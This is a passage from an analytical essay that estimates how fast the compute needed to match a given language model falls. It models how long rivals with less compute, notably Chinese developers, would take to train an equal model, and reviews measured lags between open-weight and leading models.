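C = min(A, T) × T

In the first model, the compute needed for a fixed capability is C / A, which keeps falling as algorithms improve. In the second, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T, and the compute needed stops falling at √C. A rival with less compute than that will not match the model, however good the algorithms become. The paper uses the second model as a limiting case and examines why the actual world differs from it, but it acknowledges that the first is wrong.

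Efficiency gains over LSTMs are also a poor guide to how fast a current model's compute loses value. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that all use the same methods but increasing amounts of compute. Their algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a slightly older kind of transformer. A model released in 2026 is already a transformer, so a rival in 2027 cannot save compute relative to it by switching from LSTMs.

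The evidence for this objection is good at small scales but weak at large ones. The LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 10^23 FLOP involve what Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI calls "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the growth rate makes a large difference. If the gain keeps growing 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, it reaches about 14,000 at 10^23 FLOP, but at 2-fold it would reach only 1,600. The LSTM results also depended on the settings. Turning off dropout, a technique that discourages a model from memorising its training data, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and the researchers accept that better settings might narrow the gap.

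The switch from LSTMs cannot explain a fast decline after 2023 either, because the leading language models were already transformers by then. Newer innovations might also work better at larger scales, but Ho and colleagues' 2025 data included too few starting models of different sizes to test this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past rates of progress are a bad guide to future ones.

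### Developers differ in the quality of their methods

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examined what happens if they do not. He simplified the equation to one in which only the amount of training data D matters:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − β ε

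L is the loss, B is a constant, Y is the year and Y₀ is a reference year. The term ε is how much better or worse a developer's methods are than usual for that year. The rate of progress is β_year / β. Researchers leave out ε because they cannot observe it, which does not bias the estimate if ε is unrelated to D.

Developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the fitted equation attributes some of the benefit of their methods to data and underestimates the rate of progress. If developers with excellent methods use less data because a modest amount is enough to beat their competitors, the equation overestimates it. Whitfill thought both patterns were plausible.

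He estimated the size of the error by simulation. He kept the real dataset sizes and dates, generated artificial losses with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, and ran the regression 1,000 times for each level of correlation between ε and the logarithm of D. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year at a correlation of 0.5 and 93% at −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ, and he warned against taking them too literally.

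Whitfill's more speculative calculation suggests that the estimated rate of progress is nine times too high. The rate has β in its denominator, and the 2024 study has a β of about 0.04, while experiments that hold algorithms fixed give about 0.37. Dividing the exponential growth rate (not r itself) by nine would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce r to about 1.1. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the studies could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the difference to the sizes of the models in its data.

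Ho conceded that the criticism was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his 2024 paper, but still held that the annual decline is severalfold. An r of 1.1 is hard to reconcile with the elevenfold reduction between Alibaba's two Qwen models in under eight months. The 2025 estimate avoids part of the problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of Llama models, which use the same methods at different levels of compute. Other parts of the estimate are still vulnerable, and Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost every estimate from existing models. He proposes experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

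Differences between developers can be large. A reader who replied to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two model families from other organisations, released in 2023. Gopher needed about a tenth as much compute to reach the same score on a test of commonsense reasoning. The comparison is informal, and Gopher's larger collection of books could explain the result, but it suggests that a particular rival may not have access to the best r in the industry.

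### Better data and help from other models

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at an r of 10 its methods would be about a million times as efficient. Ho found this hard to believe, since the two designs are not very different. DeepSeek-V3 uses only part of its network for each token and has newer versions of several components, but such changes have usually brought small gains.

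Ho thinks most of the improvement came from better data, an argument he credits to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now filter the text heavily, adjust the mix of sources and add synthetic data (text generated by other models), often to suit particular tasks. They also spend a lot on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and Ho puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions.

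An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, also supports this conclusion. It compares progress in model design, from GPT-2 to the openly documented OLMo-2, with progress in datasets over a similar period. The older dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newer one, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model. On a reading the essay calls naive, most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. Millidge saw signs in 2025 that algorithms, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and a new optimiser called Muon, had begun to contribute more.

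Gains from better data count towards r however large they are, but not every developer can benefit from them. Anyone can download UltraFineWeb, but a rival cannot copy the private data that a leader has bought from human experts. Data may also explain part of the gap between the older estimates near 3 and the newer ones near 10. The older study measured loss on fixed collections of text, and better training data lowers that loss only slightly. The newer studies used benchmarks that developers can prepare for with well-chosen data.

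The measured r is a circular basis for judging a release, because it partly reflects the effects of earlier releases. Stronger models supply some of the most useful training data, through distillation. Some of the models in the estimates that were trained with little compute probably owe part of their efficiency to earlier open-weight models, which developers can use as teachers or as a starting point for further training. Suppose replacement compute falls tenfold in a year if rivals can learn from a released model, and fourfold if they cannot. Someone who used an r of 10 to predict how much compute rivals would need after a year without the release would underestimate it by a factor of 2.5, and would also underestimate the effect of the release.

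Nobody has measured how large the effect of distillation is. Including distilled models hardly changed r in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, but developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation. They can also distill from closed models by training on answers obtained over the internet. The owner of a closed model can try to stop this by restricting access, but not once the weights are public. Better teacher models also keep appearing, and Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a student model can therefore be smaller each year and still reach the same level.

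### What scores and compute figures leave out

Developers increasingly train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Newer models may therefore match an older model's score without being as useful in practice, which would make r look too high. Ho thought this should make readers only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because some of the improvement does carry over to other tasks.

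Errors in compute estimates usually raise r as well. Scher's method follows the model with the lowest compute at each level, so underestimating a model's compute can make it set the trend, while overestimating it usually has no effect. An early version of his analysis gave an r of about 200 because of a few wrong entries, which he then corrected. His data also lack weak models from before 2023. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass the 5, 10, 15 and 20-point levels, although an earlier model trained with less compute had probably passed the lowest of them. Artificial Analysis had only estimated some of the older scores, but using just the models released since July 2024 left the median almost unchanged, at about 17.

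Post-training is a larger gap in the data. Scher's compute figures mostly cover pre-training, and he believes post-training added less than 10% for the vast majority of the models. That may not hold for newer ones. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and its GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models only through post-training. If a new model uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training and researchers count only the pre-training, an apparent tenfold reduction in compute is really fivefold.

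Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argued in a public exchange with Scher that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of a capability but no longer is. Scher replied that the cost of running a model is often trivial for someone planning serious harm. He cited a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks at an average cost of about $24 each. Shah agreed about catastrophic uses but thought running costs matter for the economically useful tasks models perform today. They matter more to a rival short of chips, which must use the same chips to train and run its models.

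### Shah and Scher on outlier models

Shah's first objection was that two wasteful models had produced Scher's result. He wrote that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 were widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A later model of ordinary efficiency could then look like a breakthrough. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass 45 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, a difference that no discovery in that week explains. Shah suggested separate rates for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini.

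Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. He pointed out that the 30-, 35- and 40-point levels, which did not depend on either model, had given factors of 16 to 26. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but he still thought the mean had changed a lot after removing two models, and he preferred the median.

Scher and Shah also disagreed about missing data. Developers of closed models rarely publish compute figures, so many of those models are absent from the estimates. Scher thought OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and with less compute, which would make the decline at that level less steep. Shah expected missing models to make r look too low in most cases. He mainly doubted the method itself, because the results differed so much between levels and changed a lot with choices that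 should hardly matter. He still agreed that an r of 3 was too low for catch-up progress.

The two then made forecasts about the same model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Each forecast the least compute that any model would have used to reach 65 points by September 29, 2026:

| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied r |
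|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 (2–200) |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13 (4–63) |

The central forecasts are close, although Shah expected the index to exaggerate true catch-up progress. The date has passed, but nobody can settle the forecasts by looking up current scores, because Artificial Analysis has since rescaled the index and 65 points no longer represents the same capability. A fair test would require scoring recent models on the old benchmarks and finding reliable figures for their compute. Using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the new index as the threshold would be easier, but it would change the question, since newer benchmarks may favour newer models.

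### Byrnes's lower estimate

Byrnes doubts that learning algorithms have improved nearly as fast as the headline figures suggest. Excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates that their efficiency has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He relies on Gundlach and colleagues for much of this, and says he wrote the essay quickly and has no experience of training language models.

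In his example of how scale can mislead, transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger models, the equation from the 2024 study would still show an extra tenfold algorithmic improvement. One reader doubted this because the study includes many models of different sizes and dates, so in principle it should find no progress if later models with the same compute are no better. But the reader accepted that size and date rise together so closely that the results are very noisy.

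Another reader listed many innovations that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon, which may double efficiency by itself. One of the researchers replied that Muon and several other recent advances came after their study period, which ended in mid-2023. Byrnes first put the gain at three to five times, then raised his estimate in response to such comments.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, nearly 600 times less. He suggested one possible way to divide the fall:

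| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software that uses the hardware more efficiently | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose plausible values for them rather than measuring them. Only the factors for algorithms and data reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40-fold reduction in seven years, an r of about 1.7 and a halving time of 16 months. This comparison uses real training runs and does not depend on an index of recent benchmarks. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so gains that grow with scale would barely show up. The comparison also does not measure how cheaply anyone could reproduce a modern reasoning model.

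### The range of r that remains

For general use, the evidence supports at most an r of about 2 to 20, meaning that replacement compute halves every 3 to 12 months. The low end comes from nanochat and the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, which largely leave out post-training, so 2 is a cautious value for a modern assistant. The high end is close to Scher's median of 16 and to both forecasts for 2026. Values above 20 depend on a few capability levels and on a method whose known errors mostly raise the result. Ho's personal best guess of 10 remains reasonable for a developer with good data, up-to-date methods and access to strong models as teachers. The lower part of the range is more suitable for a rival that lacks these, or for estimating what rivals could do if a particular model were never released.

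## How long until a rival with less compute could train an equal model?

If r is between 2 and 20, a rival with a tenth of the compute used in the leader's training run has to wait between nine months and more than three years before it has enough to train an equal model, assuming its compute doesn't grow. The wait is shorter if its compute grows, and longer when the time needed to learn the methods and train the model is included.

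### The waiting-time formula

Suppose a leader trains a model with C operations. On the day the model comes out, the rival's largest affordable training run is B operations. After t years an equal model needs C × r^(−t) operations, and if the rival's budget grows by a factor s each year, the rival can afford B × s^t. The wait, T, ends when these two quantities are equal:

C × r^(−T) = B × s^T

Collecting the powers on one side gives C/B = (r × s)^T. Taking logarithms then gives the waiting time in years:

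T = ln(C/B) / (ln r + ln s)

The compute gap is C/B. The result depends on r and s only through their product, so a rival with an r of 20 and a budget that triples each year waits as long as one with an r of 60 and a constant budget.

Using C assumes the leader trained its model efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size, so a rival using ordinary methods could match them with less than C from the first day. B is the compute for one training run, which is much less than a company's compute for a year. The rival partly chooses B, because it can move chips from other work.

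The growth factor s counts operations, so it includes both larger spending and cheaper chips. The formula doesn't count cheaper chips twice, because r excludes them. The value of r is specific to the rival and depends on the methods and data it can obtain. The formula also assumes that r and s are constant and that r is the same for training runs of all sizes, although some methods bring smaller gains in small runs.

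The leader's later growth does not appear in the formula, because C is fixed on the day of release.

The table gives the waiting time in months for a tenfold and a hundredfold gap, with a constant budget (s = 1) and with one that triples each year (s = 3).

| r | Tenfold gap, s = 1 | Tenfold gap, s = 3 | Hundredfold gap, s = 1 | Hundredfold gap, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 80 | 31 |
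| 3 | 25 | 13 | 50 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 31 | 19 |
| 10 | 12 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 20 | 9 | 7 | 18 | 13 |
| 60 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 11 |

A rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits twice as long as one with a tenth in every case, apart from rounding, because ln 100 is twice ln 10. For the same reason, a rival with a thousandth waits only three times as long as one with a tenth.

### Time to train and time to learn

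A rival that can afford the training run still needs time to carry it out. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustration, but the length depends on the hardware. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimated that the final run took about 33 days. He also estimated that a run the size of the one for Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, or 33 to 146 days depending on how well the cluster works. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips could in theory finish it in about five days.

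A rival can increase B by training for longer, since the same chips perform twice as many operations in twice the time. Doubling B lets the rival start ln 2 / (ln r + ln s) years earlier, which is 2.4 months at r = 10 and s = 3. Extending a run from three months to six saves 2.4 months of waiting but adds three months of training. Waiting and training together take the least time when the run lasts 1 / (ln r + ln s) years, or 3.5 months here. At r = 3 with a constant budget, the best length would be 11 months, because waiting for better methods then helps less.

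Learning the methods can take weeks or many months. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The team knew the broad outline of the design but few details. Its program used about half as much training compute and scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months. According to hearsay, Anthropic needed only about two weeks from the announcement.

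If a rival spends three months learning the methods and three months training, the wait grows by six months, from 8 to 14 months when r = 10 and s = 3, and from 25 to 31 months when r = 3 and the budget is constant.

Some rivals should add less than six months. Researchers estimate r from release dates, and a model that reaches an old capability with record-low compute has already finished training when it is released. A rival that works out the same methods at the same time as that model's developer would therefore finish its own model at about time T. A rival that first learns of the methods when the model is released should add the full six months.

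### How large is the compute gap?

Epoch AI's essay of April 2026 reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), combined. These totals include serving customers and running experiments, so they give C/B, the ratio of two training runs, only if all three companies devote the same share of their spending to their largest run. Because the comparison combines two rivals, the gap between Anthropic and either of them alone is wider.

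MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026, which allows a closer estimate of the share that goes to final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models the companies released. They found that final training runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI.

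OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs in 2024, while MiniMax spent about $32 million and Z.ai about $27 million over slightly later periods. OpenAI thus spent 15 to 18 times as much as these rivals on final runs, compared with 23 to 35 times as much on research compute as a whole. Each total covers several models. The video generator Hailuo 02 accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs, and if its whole model family is excluded, OpenAI spent about 28 times as much as MiniMax.

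Estimates for individual models suggest similar or larger gaps. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest known training run in its data, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cunningham estimated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Kimi K3 and 10^25 for LongCat 2.0. The K3 figure is uncertain because Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, and Cunningham assumed the same amount as for LongCat. ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, is one of the few Chinese models for which Epoch AI has a high-precision estimate. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, gives a speculative estimate of about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, roughly 40 times the estimate for K3.

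| What the comparison covers | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute spending | OpenAI, $5 billion | MiniMax, $141 million | 35 |
| Research compute spending | OpenAI, $5 billion | Z.ai, $216 million | 23 |
| Spending on final runs | OpenAI, $480 million | MiniMax, $32 million | 15 |
| Spending on final runs | OpenAI, $480 million | Z.ai, $27 million | 18 |
| One training run | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Kimi K3, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 21 |
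| One training run | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | LongCat 2.0, 10^25 FLOP | 50 |

A 20-fold compute gap is a reasonable central estimate for the better-equipped Chinese developers. At r = 10 with a constant budget, they would be able to train an equal model after about 16 months, compared with 12 months for a tenfold gap.

### Money and chips

Rivals may be able to afford larger training runs than they have completed. Denain and Wu's method of converting operations into dollars puts the cost of Kimi K3's final run at about $54 million, and that of a run the size of Grok 4's at about $1.1 billion. Both figures assume Nvidia H800 chips that run at a quarter of their maximum speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round.

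Chips are harder to find. At the same speed, finishing a training run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days takes about 260,000 H800s. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, which have the same peak speed as H800s. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

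China as a whole has far more compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate equivalent to 2.7 million H100s, including capacity that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. A training run the size of Grok 4's would use a tenth of that capacity for three months. The chips are spread over many owners and sites, and Cunningham points out that processors from different Chinese manufacturers cannot simply work together in one tightly synchronised cluster. Still, the government could raise B severalfold without buying anything by concentrating the country's best chips on one project.

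Chinese-made chips are a weak substitute for Nvidia's in training. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its share could stay around 1% through 2028. Cunningham estimated that an Nvidia GB300 delivers three to five times as much computation as a Huawei chip when running models, but eight to ten times as much in large training runs. He believes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs.

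Developers outside China face fewer restrictions. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and it and the other best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. A European or American developer of open models could rent some of the rest, so its B depends mostly on what investors will pay.

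### How fast do rivals' budgets grow?

The worldwide growth rate of AI computing power is a natural first value for s. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so a rival whose training budget keeps pace with the market has an s of about 2.5.

A developer that relies on Chinese hardware may expand its compute more slowly. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, a growth rate of about 1.5 times a year. Revenue is another limit, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

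Export policy and smuggling can also change B suddenly, and a constant s does not capture such jumps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. If such a decision doubles a rival's compute budget overnight and the budget is otherwise constant, the rival can train an equal model 3.6 months sooner at r = 10.

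Leaders' compute has grown faster than the market's. Training compute for the largest language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. The size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI equates a larger data centre with the ability to train more capable models. This growth doesn't change how long a rival needs to match an existing model, but it widens the compute gap for each new one. If the compute for leaders' training runs grows fivefold a year and a rival's grows 2.5-fold, the ratio between them doubles every year. At r = 10, each year's leading model then takes the rival 2.6 months longer to match than the previous year's.

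It is less clear that the gap has widened so far. Epoch AI's essay found that the difference in training compute between American and Chinese models had increased, though not dramatically. Its author weakly guessed that the difference in total compute had stayed about the same. He thought that American data-centre construction could widen the gap in the near term, and that it was unlikely to narrow much within two to three years. According to a leaked transcript reported by the Jamestown Foundation, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's compute and was two years behind as a result. Epoch AI puts the average lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 at seven months.

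### Can rivals use the improvements?

The formula holds only if the rival can use the methods behind r. If secrecy delays every improvement by three months, the wait grows by three months. If secrecy keeps some improvements from ever reaching the rival, the rival's r is permanently lower. Suppose that half of the yearly gain, measured in orders of magnitude, stays inside the leading companies. An r of 10 for those companies is then an r of 3.2 for the rival, and a tenfold gap takes 24 months to close with a constant budget.

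Pilz and colleagues argued that large developers tend to make algorithmic advances first because they can afford large teams and the best researchers. They thought unpublished advances spread mainly through people changing employers. Google, Meta and Amazon have an advantage that doesn't spread this way, because they design their own chips, which their internal teams probably use earlier and more cheaply than outside customers do.

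Researchers also move to the leading laboratories. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI's essay suggests that pay is one reason most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. Researchers who leave a small laboratory for a large one may take the small laboratory's ideas with them.

Published research helps rivals, and some of it comes from the rivals themselves. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories have developed architectural and training advances that are now industry standards. Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot, said that her company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so had to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese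 AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier, thanks to a new architecture and better training and data recipes. If that were the company's entire r, it would need 30 months to close a tenfold gap with a constant budget, or 14 months with a budget that tripled each year. The efficiency figure is the developer's own. It probably leaves out much of the gain from post-training, so the true r could well be higher.

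Methods that everyone can use shorten the time a rival needs to match an existing model, even though they don't bring the rival closer to the leader's next one. Epoch AI's essay expresses doubt that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because leaders can copy from their rivals too. This argument applies only partly here, because it concerns competition at the frontier, where an improvement that helps both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged. T concerns a model that already exists, so the leader's use of the same improvement doesn't lengthen it.

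Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, mainly helps followers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and says MiniMax used more than 13 million exchanges. Those exchanges may have produced around 100 billion tokens, while an openly documented distillation of DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller models needed only about 4 billion. Epoch AI's essay estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad set of tasks.

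A one-off reduction in the compute needed narrows the gap in the formula. If distillation cuts the necessary compute to a quarter, a tenfold gap becomes 2.5-fold, and at r = 10 the wait falls from 12 months to about 5. Estimates of r that include distilled models already reflect some of this benefit, so applying both in full would count that part twice. The benefit also shrinks as the student model gets smaller. R1 scored 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29%.

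### Compute for experiments

A developer needs much more compute than the final training run uses, because it has to test architectures, data and training methods first. Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of a programme's total compute, in line with the 10 to 23% that Denain and Wu give. He estimated that a programme to build a model like K3 mostly on Chinese hardware would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for much of a year. The final run itself would take about seven weeks on 50,000 of those chips.

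The more compute a rival uses for experiments, the less it has for the final run, and the longer T becomes. A follower that already knows which methods work could skip many experiments and put more compute into the final run. If Z.ai raised the share of its research compute that goes to final runs from 12% to 50%, B would rise fourfold. At r = 10 and s = 2.5, that would save five months. A rival cut off from the leaders' methods would have to use more of its compute to find its own.

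So far followers have not skipped most of the experiments. If they had, their final runs should take up a much larger share of research compute than OpenAI's do. MiniMax's share is larger, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Their figures also measure spending, and because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, the final run's share of operations is probably higher.

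A shortage of compute also makes it harder to find new methods, since some experiments must be large to show whether an idea works at scale. But small developers can take risks that leaders avoid, because a failed run costs them far less. Epoch AI's essay suggests that this encourages them to try unusual ideas that could save a lot of compute.

### Which input changes the wait most?

With a 20-fold gap, an r of 10 and an s of 2.5, the wait is 11 months, not counting any time for learning or training. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

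| Input changed | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| r = 2 | 22 months |
| r = 20 | 9 months |
| Constant budget (s = 1) | 16 months |
| Budget grows fivefold a year (s = 5) | 9 months |
| Tenfold gap | 9 months |
| Hundredfold gap | 17 months |

The wait is most sensitive to r when r is low. Lowering r from 10 to 2 doubles the wait, while raising it from 10 to 20 shortens it by only two months. The dispute over whether r is 20 or 60 therefore matters much less here than whether a particular rival can achieve more than 2 or 3. A low r also makes the wait depend heavily on the rival's budget. At r = 2, a rival with a constant budget waits 52 months for the same 20-fold gap, compared with 22 months if its budget grows 2.5-fold a year. When the wait is already short, the months spent learning and training can matter more than any of these changes in r or budget.

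The wait T exceeds one year when the compute gap C/B is larger than r × s, and two years when it is larger than (r × s)^2. At r = 10 and s = 2.5, those thresholds are 25 and 625. At r = 3 with a constant budget, the wait reaches one year at a gap of 3 and two years at a gap of 9. By this measure, a well-funded Chinese developer with good access to current methods is about a year from matching a leading model, or up to a year and a half if it first has to learn the methods and then train the model. With poor access to methods and a fixed supply of chips, the same developer would need more than two years.

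Universities and small companies would wait years even on favourable assumptions. At the H800 prices above, $225,000 pays for a training run of about 10^23 FLOP, a five-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. With a constant budget of that size, a group would wait nearly four years to match Grok 4 at r = 10 and almost eight at r = 3. It could wait longer if the new methods work less well in small runs.

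## How far behind have developers with less compute been in practice?

Developers with less compute have usually matched the leaders' public models within three to eight months. The waiting-time formula gives 11 months for a 20-fold compute gap, not counting the time needed to learn the methods and train the model. Lags are shortest on well-known public benchmarks and longer on private tests and long tasks. The followers had help from other companies' models, so the observed lags do not measure what they could have done alone.

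### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

A backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. Published figures are usually backward-looking because the forward-looking lag is a forecast, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

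If both developers improve at the same steady pace, the backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal. When the leader makes a sudden jump, the follower has further to go, but its backward-looking lag hardly changes. The waiting time T is a forward-looking lag, since it runs from the release of a leading model until a rival can match it. Anyone deciding whether to publish the weights of today's best model also needs the forward-looking figure.

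A backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on November 4, 2026, when Kimi's weights came out, and 93 days behind it on December 3.

### Measurements since 2023

Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resamples the benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. The open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the older leader in at least 5% of these resamples.

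By this method, open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, the lag was three months. The 5% rule is lenient, and the 2026 lag rises to six months if the open model has to outscore the closed one. The average score gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement, which is another reason to treat four months as a low figure.

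Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models shows a longer average lag of seven months since 2023. In this comparison, Epoch AI counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, so the two comparisons follow many of the same models. The different rules for equality probably explain part of the gap between three and seven months. Meta's Llama models, which count as open but not as Chinese, may explain some of the rest.

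Government testers use their own benchmarks, some of them secret. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI calculates capability much as the ECI does, but it estimates a difficulty for each task rather than each benchmark and leaves out the slope. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for a model released in June. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber capabilities to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

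The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured cyber capabilities. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag may have stopped shrinking since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a cyber lag of six to seven months in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor, though on a different set of tests.

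| Measurement | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight models | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 (4–14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
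| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight models, cyber | 4–7 |
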